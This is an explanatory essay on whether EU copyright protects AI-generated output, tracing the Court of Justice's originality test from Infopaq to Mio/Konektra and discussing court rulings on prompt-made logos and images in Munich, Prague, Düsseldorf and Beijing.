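# Whether copyright protects AI-generated content: the European rule and the incentive arguments

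## What copyright protects, and what generative AI changes

Copyright is an author's legal power to stop other people from copying a text, picture, piece of music or computer program without permission. Lawyers call this kind of power an exclusive right and the thing it covers a work. In the European Union, a work is an original creation by a human author, expressed precisely enough for others to identify it. Anything that no exclusive right covers is in the public domain, and anyone may copy, sell or alter it.

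Generative AI systems produce text, images, music and code that look like works. A user types an instruction, called a prompt, and the system returns a result within seconds or minutes. Under current EU law, if the system rather than a human determined the expression, the result has no author and copyright does not protect it. The European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a non-binding resolution, calls for fully AI-generated content to remain ineligible for copyright and for its public domain status to be made clear.

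If a competitor puts a company's machine-made illustration on its own website, the company may therefore have no copyright claim. Who, if anyone, may stop others from copying machine-made content, and would such a right do any good? Whether developers may train their models on protected works is a separate question that affects the status of output at only a few points. Szpunar (2026) advised the Court of Justice of the European Union on that question in November, in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*.

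### How copyright arises and how far it reaches

An author gets copyright automatically by creating a work, without a form, a fee or a © sign. The *Summary of the Berne Convention* by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, explains that under the 1886 convention, states may not make protection depend on any formality. The United States keeps a register, and American owners need to register to enforce their rights in court, but the right exists before registration.

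No European office examines a picture before copyright attaches to it, so nobody checks at the outset whether a human made it. The issue comes up later, when someone copies the picture, the supposed owner sues, and a judge has to reconstruct how it was made. Anyone who finds the picture online can hardly tell whether it is free to use. Partly for this reason, COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain, proposes registration as a condition of full protection in its *Policy paper #22 against new exclusive rights for AI-generated outputs*.

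The Berne Convention gives authors several rights over their works, including the rights to reproduce, translate, adapt, perform and broadcast them, and allows exceptions for uses such as quotation and teaching. It also gives authors moral rights to claim authorship and to object to changes that would harm their honour or reputation. Lucchi (2025) points out in *Generative AI and Copyright*, a study for the European Parliament, that each of the 27 EU member states has its own copyright act, and that EU directives have brought parts of them into line.

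Copyright protects expression but not ideas, as the WIPO Copyright Treaty (1996) states. Anyone may paint a lighthouse in a storm, but not by copying the particular waves, light and brushwork in another painter's picture.

The distinction matters here because a prompt is much like an order placed with an artist. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (January 2025) draws on two American disputes about such orders. In one, a non-profit organisation conceived a sculpture and asked an artist to make it. The artist was an author because he had sketched the design and executed it, while the organisation's commission and detailed suggestions amounted to ideas. In the other, a customer told a printer exactly how to rescale and reletter a collection of maps. The court held that the customer was the author because the printer had followed the instructions without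 changing the substance of the customer's expression. Neither ruling binds a European judge, but together they illustrate the question raised when someone claims authorship of a picture because they wrote the prompt, namely whether the instructions fixed the expression or left it to the person or machine that carried them out.

The European Union's *Directive 2006/116/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006) sets the copyright term at the author's life plus 70 years, counted from the first of January after the death. If an illustrator draws a picture in 2026 at the age of 30 and dies in 2076, her heirs can object to copies until the end of 2146, 120 years after she drew it. The Berne minimum is life plus 50 years, which the drafters meant to cover the author and two generations of descendants. The EU chose a longer term because people now live longer. These justifications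 do not obviously apply to a machine, but that does not settle the matter, because some of the directive's terms do not depend on a death. For an anonymous work, the 70 years start when the work lawfully reaches the public.

### Related rights, sui generis rights and patents

Related rights are separate from copyright and belong to performers and to those who invest in bringing works to an audience, such as record producers, film producers and broadcasters. Most do not require originality. In a commercial recording, for example, the songwriter holds copyright in the song, the singer holds a right in the performance, and the record company holds a right in the recording. A rival who makes a new recording of the song may therefore need the songwriter's permission but not the record company's.

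A sui generis right (Latin for "of its own kind") is an exclusive right that legislators create outside copyright for a special purpose. The EU's main example is the database right. It lets a firm that has invested substantially in gathering or checking data stop others from taking large parts of the collection, even if assembling it took no creativity.

Patents cover technical inventions that are new and not obvious. An inventor has to apply for a patent and disclose how the invention works, in return for an exclusive right of up to 20 years. A patent also binds a rival who independently came up with the same invention, whereas someone who writes an existing melody without having heard it does not infringe copyright.

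A machine-made song or film without copyright is therefore not always free to copy. COMMUNIA observes that someone who prompts an AI system for audio could hold the record producer's right in the resulting file, even if nobody composed or performed the music. The association regards this as a defect, because related rights exist to reward effort and investment, and a one-line prompt involves little of either. The right would also be narrower than copyright in the song, since it would cover only the recording and anyone could still play the tune.

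### From a prompt to a picture

Generative models work from statistical patterns in very large collections of examples. Brando (2025), in *Technological Aspects of Generative AI in the Context of Copyright*, explains them by contrast with older systems. A conventional classifier receives a photograph of a dog and returns the breed, and for a given photograph it always returns the same answer. A generative model runs in the opposite direction: it receives the breed and returns a photograph. Countless photographs would do. The model therefore has to represent a whole range of plausible results, some likelier than others, and Brando writes this as a conditional probability,

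p(X | y, z),

where X is the output, y is the request and z is a random quantity. The user supplies y. The computer normally draws z afresh on each run, and so the same request may yield a spaniel asleep on a sofa the first time and a spaniel running across a beach the second.

To generate text, a language model calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The system draws one token using these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. A different draw in the first sentence can lead to a different paragraph.

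Some systems let the user hold the random part of the process constant. Midjourney, an image generator, starts each picture from a field of visual noise, like television static, and a number called the seed determines the noise. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, a user who enters the same prompt with the same seed, say 123, gets nearly identical images. This repeatability is weaker than control, because the user doesn't know what seed 123 will produce until the picture appears, and choosing 124 instead expresses no preference about what the picture shows. Some systems also expand the user's prompt before it reaches the image model, as ChatGPT did for OpenAI's DALL·E 3, so even the request is only partly in the user's words.

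The Office tested this with a prompt for a picture of a cat in a robe. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, by an American group that speaks for copyright owners, lists details in the output that the prompt had not specified: the cat's breed, colouring, size, pose and facial expression, clothes under the robe, and an out-of-place human hand. The Office concluded that prompts alone give a user too little control for authorship. It tied that conclusion to the technology generally available in January 2025, and a model that follows instructions more closely would presumably add fewer unwanted details. But a prompt of fifty words cannot specify everything visible in a detailed picture, and when the user gives only a single prompt, the model fills in the rest.

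### Between AI-generated output and AI-assisted work

Few things people make with AI are entirely machine-made, and a great many are entirely or mostly human-made. COMMUNIA sorts them by who controlled each phase of the creative process, which it divides into conception, execution and redaction (selection and editing).

At one end, a user types "cartoon spaceship" and keeps the best result. The user contributed the idea and the final choice, but the model produced the shape of the hull, the colours and the angle of view. The image is AI-generated output, and in the EU nobody holds copyright in it.

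At the other end, a film editor uses an AI tool to remove a crowd from the background of a shot. People wrote, lit and acted the scene, and the tool edited their expression. The film is an AI-assisted work, and its copyright is unaffected. Much the same is true of a songwriter who asks a chatbot for ideas but writes all the lines herself.

*Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with images from Midjourney, is partly protected. In 2023 the U.S. Copyright Office registered its human-written text and the selection and arrangement of words and pictures, but not the Midjourney images themselves. A rival publisher who reprinted the comic would therefore infringe, while someone who put a single generated picture on a mug would not. According to COMMUNIA, European law allows the same kind of split, with copyright in the human parts of a mixed work and none in the rest.

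The harder case is a user who refines a prompt thirty or forty times until the picture resembles what she had in mind. COMMUNIA thinks this process may, depending on the facts, bring the result close enough to the user's own idea to count as hers. The U.S. Copyright Office rejected the argument that repeated prompting makes the result the user's own. No EU legislation specifically addresses the point. CADE's *Copyright and artificial intelligence*, a summary of a December 2025 briefing by the European Parliament's research service, reports that member states broadly agree that copyright requires "significant" human input, but that there is no clear threshold for how much. Effort, skill and money do not by themselves make a work original in EU law, and a user who ran four hundred prompts and kept one picture may have worked hard without shaping its expression.

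### Two families of justification

There are two main kinds of argument for copyright. The first is that authors deserve it. One version, associated with Kant and Hegel, holds that a work carries something of its maker's personality, so misusing the work wrongs the maker. Another, which goes back to John Locke, holds that people have a claim to what they produce by their own labour. Continental European law leans towards this first kind of argument, and more towards personality than labour. The French and German terms for copyright, *droit d'auteur* and *Urheberrecht*, both mean "author's right". Moral rights fit this approach, as does the European Union's term directive, under which a photograph is original if it reflects its author's personality, whatever its merit or purpose.

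The second family justifies copyright by its consequences, and most economists who write on copyright start from it. A novel or a film costs far more to make than to copy. If copyists could sell it the day after publication without having paid to make it, fewer people would fund novels and films, and the public would be worse off. On this view, copyright is meant to encourage investment, and it is worth having as long as the public gains more from the works it encourages than it loses from restricted access. The preamble to the 1996 WIPO Copyright Treaty calls copyright an "incentive for literary and artistic creation". The two traditions differ in emphasis, and EU legislation draws on both. The same term directive that refers to the author's personality also justifies a high level of protection by the creativity it sustains, which benefits authors, industries and consumers.

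The first family of justifications offers little support for protecting AI-generated output, because no human personality shows in the expression, though someone who laboured over the prompts could still try a Lockean claim. COMMUNIA maintains that neither philosophy would justify extending copyright to non-human authors. That is surely right if the machine would own the copyright, because an exclusive right cannot induce software to produce more. The incentive argument could still apply to a firm that pays for the software and employs people to run it, since the firm might spend less if competitors could copy the results. Any case for a new right therefore has to rest mainly on a factual claim about how such firms would behave.

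The same reasoning can count against protection. Human illustrators and composers respond to incentives too, and the European Parliament fears that competition from cheap AI-generated content will lead some of them to give up. When the U.S. Copyright Office invited comments in 2023, some commenters predicted that protecting AI output would give the public more works, and others predicted that a growing volume of such output would weaken people's incentives to create.

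## The Court of Justice's test for a protected work

EU copyright legislation contains no general definition of a work. The Court of Justice of the European Union has developed one by answering questions from national courts, which then decide the disputes. Its fullest recent answer is the judgment of 4 December 2025 known as Mio/Konektra, which concerned dining tables and shelves.

### Two furniture disputes

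In October 2021, the Swedish manufacturer Asplund sued the furniture group Mio (IP Helpdesk, 2025). Asplund thought Mio's Cord dining tables were too similar to its own Palais Royal series. It won at first instance, and Mio appealed to the Svea Court of Appeal in Stockholm. According to the Polish legal site codozasady.pl, Mio argued that Palais Royal was merely a variation on existing designs. In Germany, the Swiss firm USM accused the online retailer konektra of selling a copy of USM Haller, a shelving system of chromed tubes, ball-shaped connectors and coloured metal panels. In both cases, the claimant relied on copyright and the defendant denied that the furniture qualified for it.

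The Court's press release, CJEU's *Copyright protection for utilitarian objects is subject to the same requirements* (2025), explains that useful objects face the same standard as anything else. The author must have made free and creative choices, and the object must reflect the author's personality through them. Furniture is a useful test because its designer is free to decide only part of it. A choice dictated by technique or another constraint is not free, so a designer who makes a table 74 centimetres high because people have to sit at it has hardly chosen at all. Even a free choice is not enough if it leaves no imprint of her personality on the object. If she picks dark grey over black from a supplier's colour card, for example, it would be hard to find her personality in the result.

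The European Copyright Society, a group of academics, proposes a similar sequence in *The Protection of Works of Applied Art under EU Copyright Law*. A judge would identify the unconstrained choices, discard the uncreative ones, and check whether the rest gave the object features that reflect its individual author. The Society counts choices as uncreative if they are obvious, follow a trend or are merely skilful.

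The person who claims copyright has to prove it. A judge must identify the creative choices in the object. IPPT's *CJEU about the originality, concept of work and copyright infringement* (2025) sets out that the judge may not presume a choice was creative just because nothing dictated it. The designer's intentions matter only if they are expressed in the object, because copyright does not protect ideas. Rosati (2025), in *CJEU broadly follows AG and recognizability approach in Mio/konektra judgment*, adds that it makes no difference whether an author thought himself a great artist or was drunk at the time. A table also does not qualify as a work just because it is beautiful or is in a museum.

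The Court also distinguished copyright from design protection, which covers the appearance of new and distinctive products. Design law protects a product for a limited period so that the manufacturer can recover its investment in creating and producing it. Copyright lasts much longer, and the Court reserves it for works, so heavy investment in a product does not help it qualify.

### From eleven words to a folding bicycle

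The test goes back to a 2009 case about newspaper cuttings. Infopaq, a Danish company, monitored the press for clients. It scanned newspapers, searched the text for keywords, and stored and printed each hit with the five words on each side. The Danish newspaper publishers' association objected. Denmark's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether printing eleven words could amount to copying part of a work. The governing directive, Directive 2001/29, did not define a work.

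In *Infopaq International A/S v Danske Dagblades Forening* (2009), the Court of Justice derived a general test for protected works from related legal texts. EU directives on computer programs, databases and photographs all used the standard of the "author's own intellectual creation", and the Berne Convention's provisions on collections and on news of the day seemed to presuppose intellectual creations as well. The Court concluded that Directive 2001/29 rested on the same principle. A single word could not meet the standard, but a writer could be creative in choosing, ordering and combining words, and eleven in a row might be enough. The Danish court had to decide whether they were. The ruling considerably widened the standard by applying it to works in general, since legislators had written it for three kinds of subject matter.

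Two years later the Court applied the standard to portrait photographs. Eva-Maria Painer had photographed an Austrian girl, Natascha K., who was abducted in 1998 at the age of ten. When Natascha escaped in 2006, several newspapers and magazines printed the old portraits without Painer's consent. Some also printed a computer-made picture, based on the portraits, of how Natascha might now look. Austria's Supreme Court had reasoned that portrait photographers have little creative freedom and that their protection is therefore narrow.

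The Court of Justice found that a portrait photographer can make creative choices at several stages (CJEU press release, 2011). She can choose the background, pose and lighting beforehand; the framing, angle and atmosphere when she takes the picture; and the developing technique or software afterwards. Through these choices she can give the portrait her "personal touch". Wolters Kluwer's *Another piece of the puzzle, or is it* traces the reference to personality to the preamble of the term directive, and the phrase about free and creative choices to a 2011 case on football broadcasts. In that case the Court declined to treat the matches themselves as works, because the rules of the game leave no room for creative freedom.

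Before the judgment, the copyright scholar Stef van Gompel had objected on the Kluwer Copyright Blog (2011) that a traditional school portrait involves few individual choices, and that various countries therefore protect such pictures only narrowly. The CJEU nevertheless ruled that a portrait that qualifies as a work gets no weaker protection than any other work. A photograph therefore gets the full copyright term if it reflects even modest creative choices, and no copyright if it doesn't. Some countries, such as Germany and Italy, give simple photographs a related right with a shorter term (Berbec, 2025, *Intent, control and creative freedom in AI-Supported Output*).

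The Court held in Football Dataco (2012) that labour and skill could not justify copyright in football fixture lists if the lists expressed no originality. Companies connected with the English and Scottish leagues had claimed copyright in the annual lists, which take considerable work to draw up. British courts had previously looked for labour and skill, as Cox (2019) explains in *When creative collaboration goes wrong*. The Court repeated its holding in Funke Medien (2019), a case about German military reports. Kangxin's *The upcoming Mio/konektra judgment* cites that case to show that mere intellectual effort is irrelevant.

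In Cofemel (2019), a case about jeans and T-shirts, the Court held that an attractive appearance is not enough to make a design original. It also required that others be able to identify the work precisely and objectively. An earlier claim to copyright in the taste of a cheese had failed on this condition. Brompton (2020) concerned a folding bicycle whose patent had expired. According to the Belgian law firm De Bandt, the Court held that a partly technical object can be a work if technical considerations did not prevent the author from expressing his or her personality in it.

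An AI-generated picture easily meets the condition of precision, because anyone can see exactly what is in the file. Under these judgments, it does not matter whether the picture is attractive or how long its user worked on it.

### A teacher's Facebook post

The threshold is nonetheless low for people. On 3 September 2026, in case C-598/24, the Court considered a Romanian teacher's Facebook post, a "short guide" in which she told her pupils' parents that she did not want presents from them. A journalist copied the whole text into an online article without asking her. Two Bucharest courts rejected her claim. The appeal court did so because it found no artistic dimension in the text.

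The Court of Justice held that a social media post like the teacher's can be a work if it is an intellectual creation that reflects its author's personality. Managing IP's *Social media posts can be copyright-protected works* (2026), an article by lawyers who represent the teacher, reports that length, literary genre and online publication are irrelevant unless they result from constraints that left her no creative freedom. The Court added that she appeared to have made free and creative choices, but left that assessment to the Romanian court. According to Lauwereys (2026), in *Romanian law undermines copyright rules on social media posts*, newspapers may still rely on an exception for reporting current events to use such posts.

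A chatbot could write a very similar post in a few seconds, and a reader might not be able to tell the two apart. Copyright could still protect the teacher's post and not the chatbot's, because protection depends on how a text was created rather than on its length or polish.

### Why a human author is necessary

The Court has not yet ruled on whether copyright protects AI output. Preiss (2025), in *Questions hang over AI-generated works after EU ruling on limits of copyright*, reported that experts expected Mio/Konektra to complicate claims to such protection, but the judgment did not settle them. In Like Company v Google, the Court's first case on generative AI, Szpunar's opinion of November 2026 concerns press publishers' rights and training. Until the Court rules, national judges must themselves apply the general test to prompts, as a Munich court did with three logos. The exclusion of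 output without a human author is therefore an inference, though a well-founded one.

The test rests mainly on the phrase "author's own intellectual creation". Since Infopaq this has been a condition of copyright, so no special rule is needed to exclude something that fails it, such as a sunset. Mio/Konektra strengthens the case for excluding AI-generated content. A model determines partly at random the details that a prompt leaves open. Nothing technical requires a particular wave in a picture to break to the left, and in that sense the detail is free, but it can't express an author's personality because no author chose it.

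One could object that the Court developed this language to separate creative people from merely diligent ones, without machines in mind. Berbec also cites van Gompel's view that a "personal touch" need not be a recognisable signature or style. If personality comes down to making choices, perhaps a model's selections could count. But the Court always attributes the choices to an author, and calling the model's random draws choices does not give them one. If the user is supposed to be the author, the question is again what the user chose. Advocate General Verica Trstenjak, who advised the Court in Painer, wrote that only human creations qualify, including those made with a technical aid such as a camera. Her opinion did not bind the Court, and the judgment did not adopt that sentence, but the Court described stages of choice that a person carries out.

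The directives on computer programs and databases come close to an explicit rule that the author must be human. They define the author as the natural person or group of natural persons who created the program or database, but let member states designate a company as rightholder. Such a company can own what its staff created, which is different from owning something that nobody created. EU directives contain no equally general definition of the author of a picture or a song.

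The length of protection is a weaker argument for requiring a human author. The term normally runs from the author's death, and software does not die. This suggests that the drafters had people in mind, but legislators can choose a different starting point, as they did for anonymous works, where the term runs from publication. An anonymous work still has an author, however, and if the author comes forward in time, the ordinary term applies. The exception is therefore evidence that a term can run without a known date of death, but poor evidence that a work can exist without an author. The rules on term are consistent with a requirement of a human author but do not prove that there is one.

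The Berne Convention can be read either way on AI output. It covers "every production in the literary, scientific and artistic domain", whatever its form, and in the case of the Facebook post the Court relied on its reference to "other writings" to take a broad view of what can be a work. Read alone, this wording might even include a machine's productions. But the convention grants its rights to authors, whom it never defines, generally counts the minimum term of protection from their deaths, and describes protected collections as "intellectual creations". The history of photography is a reason not to infer too much from what the convention leaves out. According to Berbec, the 1886 text left the protection of photographs to countries that already treated them as artistic works, and photographs joined the convention's list of works only in 1948. In any case, Berne sets only a minimum level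 of protection. It does not oblige the EU to protect AI output, and it would not stop the EU from creating a separate right for it.

The preamble to Directive 2001/29 is also mixed. It refers to authors and performers needing an appropriate reward to continue their creative work, and to the independence and dignity of artistic creators. Those passages make little sense for software. The preamble also states that copyright will encourage "substantial investment in creativity and innovation", which a firm that pays for generated pictures might quote in its favour. But the Court has never treated investment as a substitute for an author's creativity, and EU law gives investors other rights.

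### A generated picture, stage by stage

Applying the test to a picture means looking for human choices at each stage of its production. The legal scholars Bernt Hugenholtz and João Pedro Quintais divide production into conception, execution and redaction, as COMMUNIA does. A 2020 study for the European Commission derived these phases from Painer. According to Berbec, the study found that people can make enough creative choices during conception and redaction, while the AI system largely controls execution. For the early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, the study found little human choice beyond the opening sentence that a user typed and concluded that such output would not qualify.

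Suppose a designer wants a poster for a harbour festival showing a lighthouse in a storm, seen from a small boat, in the style of a woodcut, with one lit window. Most of this is an idea, which anyone may use. After the judgment on the Facebook post, her eighty-word prompt describing it could be a work even though it is short, but copyright in the prompt would not give her copyright in the picture. Her position improves if she also uploads her own drawing of the headland and the model preserves its lines, because the poster then includes something she drew.

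During execution the model determines the shape of the waves, the fall of the light and the cut of the lines. The designer asks for a lower horizon, then a darker sky, then a boat with a torn sail. Each instruction narrows the range of possible pictures, and some of what she specified may be recognisable in the result. A judge would have to decide which features of the final image she determined. Under Football Dataco, forty rounds of prompting count for more than one round only if they put more of her creative choices into the picture. Current systems accept sketches, marked areas and successive corrections, which GPT-3 did not, so the 2020 study's result for GPT-3 does not automatically apply to them.

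She then picks one picture out of forty. It is unclear whether this choice makes her an author. Berbec notes that some scholars accept selection as creative when a photographer shoots a rapid burst and keeps the best frame. But that photographer has usually also chosen the place, moment and framing of the burst. The designer chooses among finished pictures whose details the model supplied, as a magazine editor chooses from an agency's catalogue, and choosing a picture is not thought to make the editor its photographer. If the designer arranged a dozen of the pictures into a series, she might at most have copyright in the arrangement, as with *Zarya of the Dawn*.

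Finally, she edits the image. She paints out a gull, redraws the lamp room, changes the colour of the sea and crops the picture so that the beam runs into the corner. According to Berbec, the Paris Court of Appeal relied on comparable editing in a 2013 case about photographs of furniture, noting that the photographer had reworked the images with software, cleaned the backgrounds and erased superfluous elements. Some retouching, such as removing a stray pixel, is not creative, but redrawing the lamp room could well be. If so, the designer would have an AI-assisted work, with copyright in what she contributed.

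She can only stop others from copying the creative elements she contributed. Under Mio/Konektra, a claimant has to show that the copyist took creative elements of the work in a recognisable form, and a similar overall impression is not enough. If another festival uses the waves and the woodcut style but not her lamp room or her cropping, she probably has no claim. Rosati criticises the Court for not saying who has to recognise the copied elements. An interior designer may notice details in a table that an ordinary buyer overlooks, and Rosati expects at least as much uncertainty with AI output.

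The designer may also have trouble proving which elements are hers. Wolters Kluwer's *Author's own personality reflected in works of applied art* points out that AI output can mislead judges who focus on the finished object, because a few instructions may produce something that looks original. It proposes that claimants who used AI should bear a heavier burden of proof and disclose more about how they worked. Under Mio/Konektra, judges may consider the creative process to the extent that the object expresses it, but they may not treat it as decisive. Drafts, prompts and layered files would therefore help the designer only by showing where her choices appear in the poster.

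### The comparison with a camera

Many nineteenth-century Europeans doubted photographs for much the same reason. They regarded a photograph as the product of a machine and light, and courts had to be persuaded that the photographer contributed anything. France's highest court accepted in 1862 that photographers could contribute through choices such as lighting and angle. Berbec argues that generative AI deserves the same reconsideration. In her account, taking a photograph involves a series of decisions, not just pressing the shutter, and an AI system similarly converts a user's decisions into a preliminary image.

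The obvious objection is that a photographer controls more than a prompter does. If she steps to the left or moves a lamp, she can see how the framing or the shadows change before she takes the picture. A prompter who adds the word "melancholy" has to wait to see what the model produces, and countless pictures would fit that word.

But photographers often control very little. In an American dispute over the Netflix series *Tiger King*, discussed by Szynol (2025), a trial court found some originality of angle, lighting and framing in footage from a camera that its operator had left running on a tripod. Berbec gives the example of a street photographer whose picture includes a stranger who happened to walk into it. A person who spends hours refining a prompt seems to exercise a good deal of control by comparison. The American ruling does not bind European judges, and after Mio/Konektra they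 would have to find the operator's creative choices instead of presuming them from the position of the tripod. Still, denying copyright to every AI user because some details came as a surprise would be inconsistent, since surprising details do not count against a street photographer.

The right measure is probably whether a person directly fixes visible features of the image, not how much control she has in total. The street photographer did not plan the stranger, but she chose where to stand and when to press the shutter, and both choices are visible in the framing. The person with the tripod made fewer choices, perhaps too few for a European court, but placing the camera directly fixed the angle of view. A plain prompt specifies what the picture should contain but leaves its depiction to the system. The camera comparison is therefore most persuasive where the user fixes visible features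 herself, for example by supplying a composition or repainting part of the image, and least persuasive where she only describes a subject and accepts the result.

Berbec tries to bridge this gap with a distinction from the philosophy of art. A user who sets out to make a digital painting nearly always gets one, even if it contains colours she didn't expect, so the output matches her basic intention. Jackson Pollock also intended to make a painting without planning every drip. But Pollock moved the paint himself, whereas a customer who commissions a portrait gets the kind of thing he intended without being its painter. Berbec accepts that intention and control cannot establish originality without free and creative choices. Three months after her article appeared, the Court held in Mio/Konektra that an author's intentions count only to the extent that the work expresses them.

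## Three AI-generated logos in a Munich court

Two acquaintances in Germany had been arguing about whether copyright covers what AI systems produce. One of them used a generative AI system to make three logos for his personal website: a handshake with a ringing bell, an envelope in front of a building with columns, and a laptop with a law book floating in front of its screen. The other copied all three onto his own website without permission. In July 2025 the first man demanded in writing that the other take them down, and sued when that failed.

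Munich's local court, the Amtsgericht München, dismissed the claim on 13 February 2026. Its judgment in case 142 C 9786/25, *Urheberrechtlicher Schutz von anhand generativer KI erstellten Erzeugnissen* (2026), quotes many of the prompts, so readers can compare what the claimant specified with what he left open.

The dispute looks partly staged. The claimant had told the defendant about the logos and warned him of a lawsuit if he used them without permission. The local court told the defendant that he could object to its jurisdiction, but he chose not to. The court suspected an academic interest and remarked that judges are not there to write legal opinions for the parties. It heard the case anyway because both men said they also needed to settle who could use the pictures, and the court could not disprove this.

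An Amtsgericht is one of Germany's lowest civil courts, and its judgment does not bind other judges. But the claimant in this case wanted an answer to a legal question and had little reason to hide how he worked, so he was unusually open about it in the court record.

### Tool or contractor

The claimant called the AI system a tool. He said he had imagined the logos and then used prompts to produce them, either through one carefully tested instruction or through repeated corrections. He compared himself to a sculptor who chips away at a stone, checks the statue against his idea of it at every stage and corrects it where necessary.

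The defendant replied that the claimant had only supplied ideas or placed an order. He argued that users do not control the result, because neither they nor the developers can predict in detail what picture a system will produce. He added that anyone can quickly produce masses of complex pictures this way, which he took as a sign that the human contribution had almost disappeared.

The point about speed is weak, because a snapshot takes a fraction of a second and the Court of Justice still protects photographs that show creative choices. The point about control is stronger, and it also weakens the comparison with a sculptor, who removes the stone himself.

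### Creative elements that dominate the output

The court started from the EU originality test and asked how much creative influence the claimant had over a software-controlled process. In its view, a user can have such influence through sufficiently individual settings or, step by step, through later prompts. Picking one result from several proposals is not enough. The user's input must shape the output in a way that others can objectively identify. The court held that this happens only if the creative elements in the prompts dominate the output so strongly that the object as a whole counts as the user's own original creation.

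General, open-ended instructions do not meet this standard, even if there are many and each one changes the picture. The claimant also pointed out that he used a paid premium version of the system. The court considered this irrelevant, along with the care he had put into his prompts. It explained that copyright rewards only the result of creative activity, not investment, time or diligence.

The word "dominate" may be too strict. The Court of Justice has never required an author's choices to outweigh everything else in an object, and in Brompton it accepted that a bicycle with a partly technical shape could be a work. A designer who redraws only the lamp room in a generated poster should still have copyright in that part, though it hardly dominates the poster. The Munich court did not have to decide such a case, because the claimant had only written prompts and chosen among the results.

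### The three prompts

For the laptop logo, the claimant typed a two-line prompt asking for a "simple but unusual" logo for a website where people can read the texts of laws. The court found no creative decision in the prompt that could have influenced the output.

The envelope logo was harder to dismiss, because the claimant had "formulated and tested" a prompt of 1,700 characters, about a page of a paperback. Much of it described qualities that any customer might want. He asked for an "original, abstract logo" in a "Clean flat design with custom geometric abstraction" that showed "clear evidence of creative interpretation", which left the system to supply the originality. He offered waves, rays, concentric circles or unfolding shapes as alternative ways to represent communication. He named an exact shade of navy blue but allowed other colours "if you deem them a good fit". The court concluded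 that he had left the creative decisions to the system and that the prompt was no different from a written brief to a human designer.

The handshake logo comes closest to the sculptor's way of working. In the first prompt, the claimant asked for a logo for an app that notifies people about jobs, combining a handshake and a bell into "something unique and creative". The system returned four proposals, and the claimant chose one and began to correct it. Some corrections addressed obvious errors, such as fingers in the wrong skin colour or a broken image. In others, the claimant asked for one hand to be "more feminin", the hands "a bit more filigree" and the bell "more artistic". The court regarded most of these steps as craftsmanship or open-ended requests, and found that they influenced the features the system had already generated only slightly, if at all.

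The claimant was more specific in one instruction, asking for darker skin on the hand in the suit sleeve and lighter skin on the hand without a sleeve, "to represent diversity". Nothing technical dictated that choice, and it is visible in the logo, so a more generous court might have counted it as creative. It would still have been a weak basis for copyright, because anyone may use the idea of showing two skin colours and the system drew the hands. At best, he might have been able to stop others from copying that particular combination of sleeve and skin colour.

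Mondaq's *A German court rules that AI generated designs do not benefit from* suggests that the older British test of skill, labour and judgement might have helped him with this logo, because he had evidently worked to refine it. A German court could not apply that test after Football Dataco.

### The comparison with a designer's brief

In its litigation over AI images, the U.S. government cites two more American cases that ended the same way as the dispute over the commissioned sculpture. A builder who gave a contractor a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan was not the author of the finished drawings, and a woman who described her company's needs to programmers was not an author of the program.

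German law makes it hard for a customer to claim authorship of a painter's work. Two months before the logo case, Munich's higher regional court (OLG München) ruled in *Tatsächliche Vermutung für (Mit-)Urheberschaft bei eigenhändiger Herstellung eines Kunstwerks* (2025) on an artwork that one person had made by hand. Judges normally presume that this person is the sole author, and someone else cannot defeat the presumption merely by asserting that he gave instructions so precise that the artist had no creative freedom.

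The comparison is limited because a human designer is the author of a commissioned logo and can transfer the rights of use to the customer, while an AI-generated logo has no copyright to transfer. The brief gives the customer equally little claim to authorship in both cases. A business that needs to stop others from copying its logo therefore has a practical reason to pay a human designer, even though an AI tool costs only a few cents per picture.

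### Prague and Düsseldorf

The Municipal Court in Prague had reached a similar result on 11 October 2023, in case 10 C 13/2023. The claimant had asked OpenAI's image generator DALL·E for a picture of two parties signing a business contract in a formal setting, with only their hands visible. A law firm copied the picture onto its website. The court held that the picture was not a work because no natural person had created it, and that the prompt was at most an idea. It also found that the claimant had not proved his authorship, since he had offered only his own account. Because the prompt was short and the evidence meagre, the case is of little help in predicting how courts would treat users who contribute more to the image.

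The Düsseldorf Higher Regional Court's decision of 2 April 2026 (I-20 W 2/26) carries more weight because it comes from an appeal court, although it concerned a preliminary injunction and did not follow a full trial. According to Fstoppers' *A German Court Says an AI Comic Made From a Dog Photo*, a photographer who sells underwater portraits of dogs had fallen out with a former partner, who ran a dog school. He had uploaded her photo of a dog reaching for a red toy into an AI system and published the resulting comic-style picture on his website.

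In this case, the alleged copyist stood to gain if the AI picture was a work. German law lets people publish a new work that keeps a sufficient distance from the older one that inspired it, and the lower court had rejected the photographer's application on that ground. The appeal court disagreed with this reasoning. As heise online's *AI images in copyright law* explains, the court held that the exemption applies only if the new picture is itself a work, and that the alleged copyist therefore had to show what he had contributed. He did not explain his prompts or creative decisions, even after the court told him to, so the court treated his picture as unprotected.

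He still won, because the judges compared the two pictures element by element and found that he had taken only the motif, a dog reaching for a toy underwater, and not the photographer's perspective, framing, sharpness or lighting. A picture can therefore lack copyright without infringing anyone else's. The dog school could keep using its comic dog but presumably could not stop the photographer from copying it.

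The Düsseldorf court left open the possibility of copyright for users who prompt an AI. According to heise online, the user's personality may show in the picture through very detailed settings, continuous and specific corrections, or a deliberate creative selection among intermediate results. The law firm summary *AI output and copyright infringement*, from D Young & Co, adds that simply selecting one of several suggestions is not enough, and describes protection as exceptional. The two accounts are compatible if selection counts only when the user has also shaped the options. Neither the Munich nor the Düsseldorf court has yet found that a set of prompts met the standard.

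### Long prompting in Beijing and Colorado

The best-known judgment in favour of a prompter comes from China. In Li v Liu, decided in November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court considered a portrait of a young woman that Li had made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. Liu, a blogger, had removed the watermark with Li's user name and used the portrait to illustrate a poem. Li had entered a long list of terms describing the woman's appearance, the pose, the light and the photographic style, and another list of things to avoid. He had then changed settings and added terms in stages, and he showed the court how the picture changed as a result.

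The court held that these choices reflected Li's aesthetic judgement and made the portrait his work. It ordered Liu to apologise and pay 500 yuan, roughly €65. It also reasoned that copyright exists to encourage creation and that protecting such pictures would encourage people to create with the newest tools. The judges offered no evidence for this prediction, and Li made his picture before he knew whether any court would protect it.

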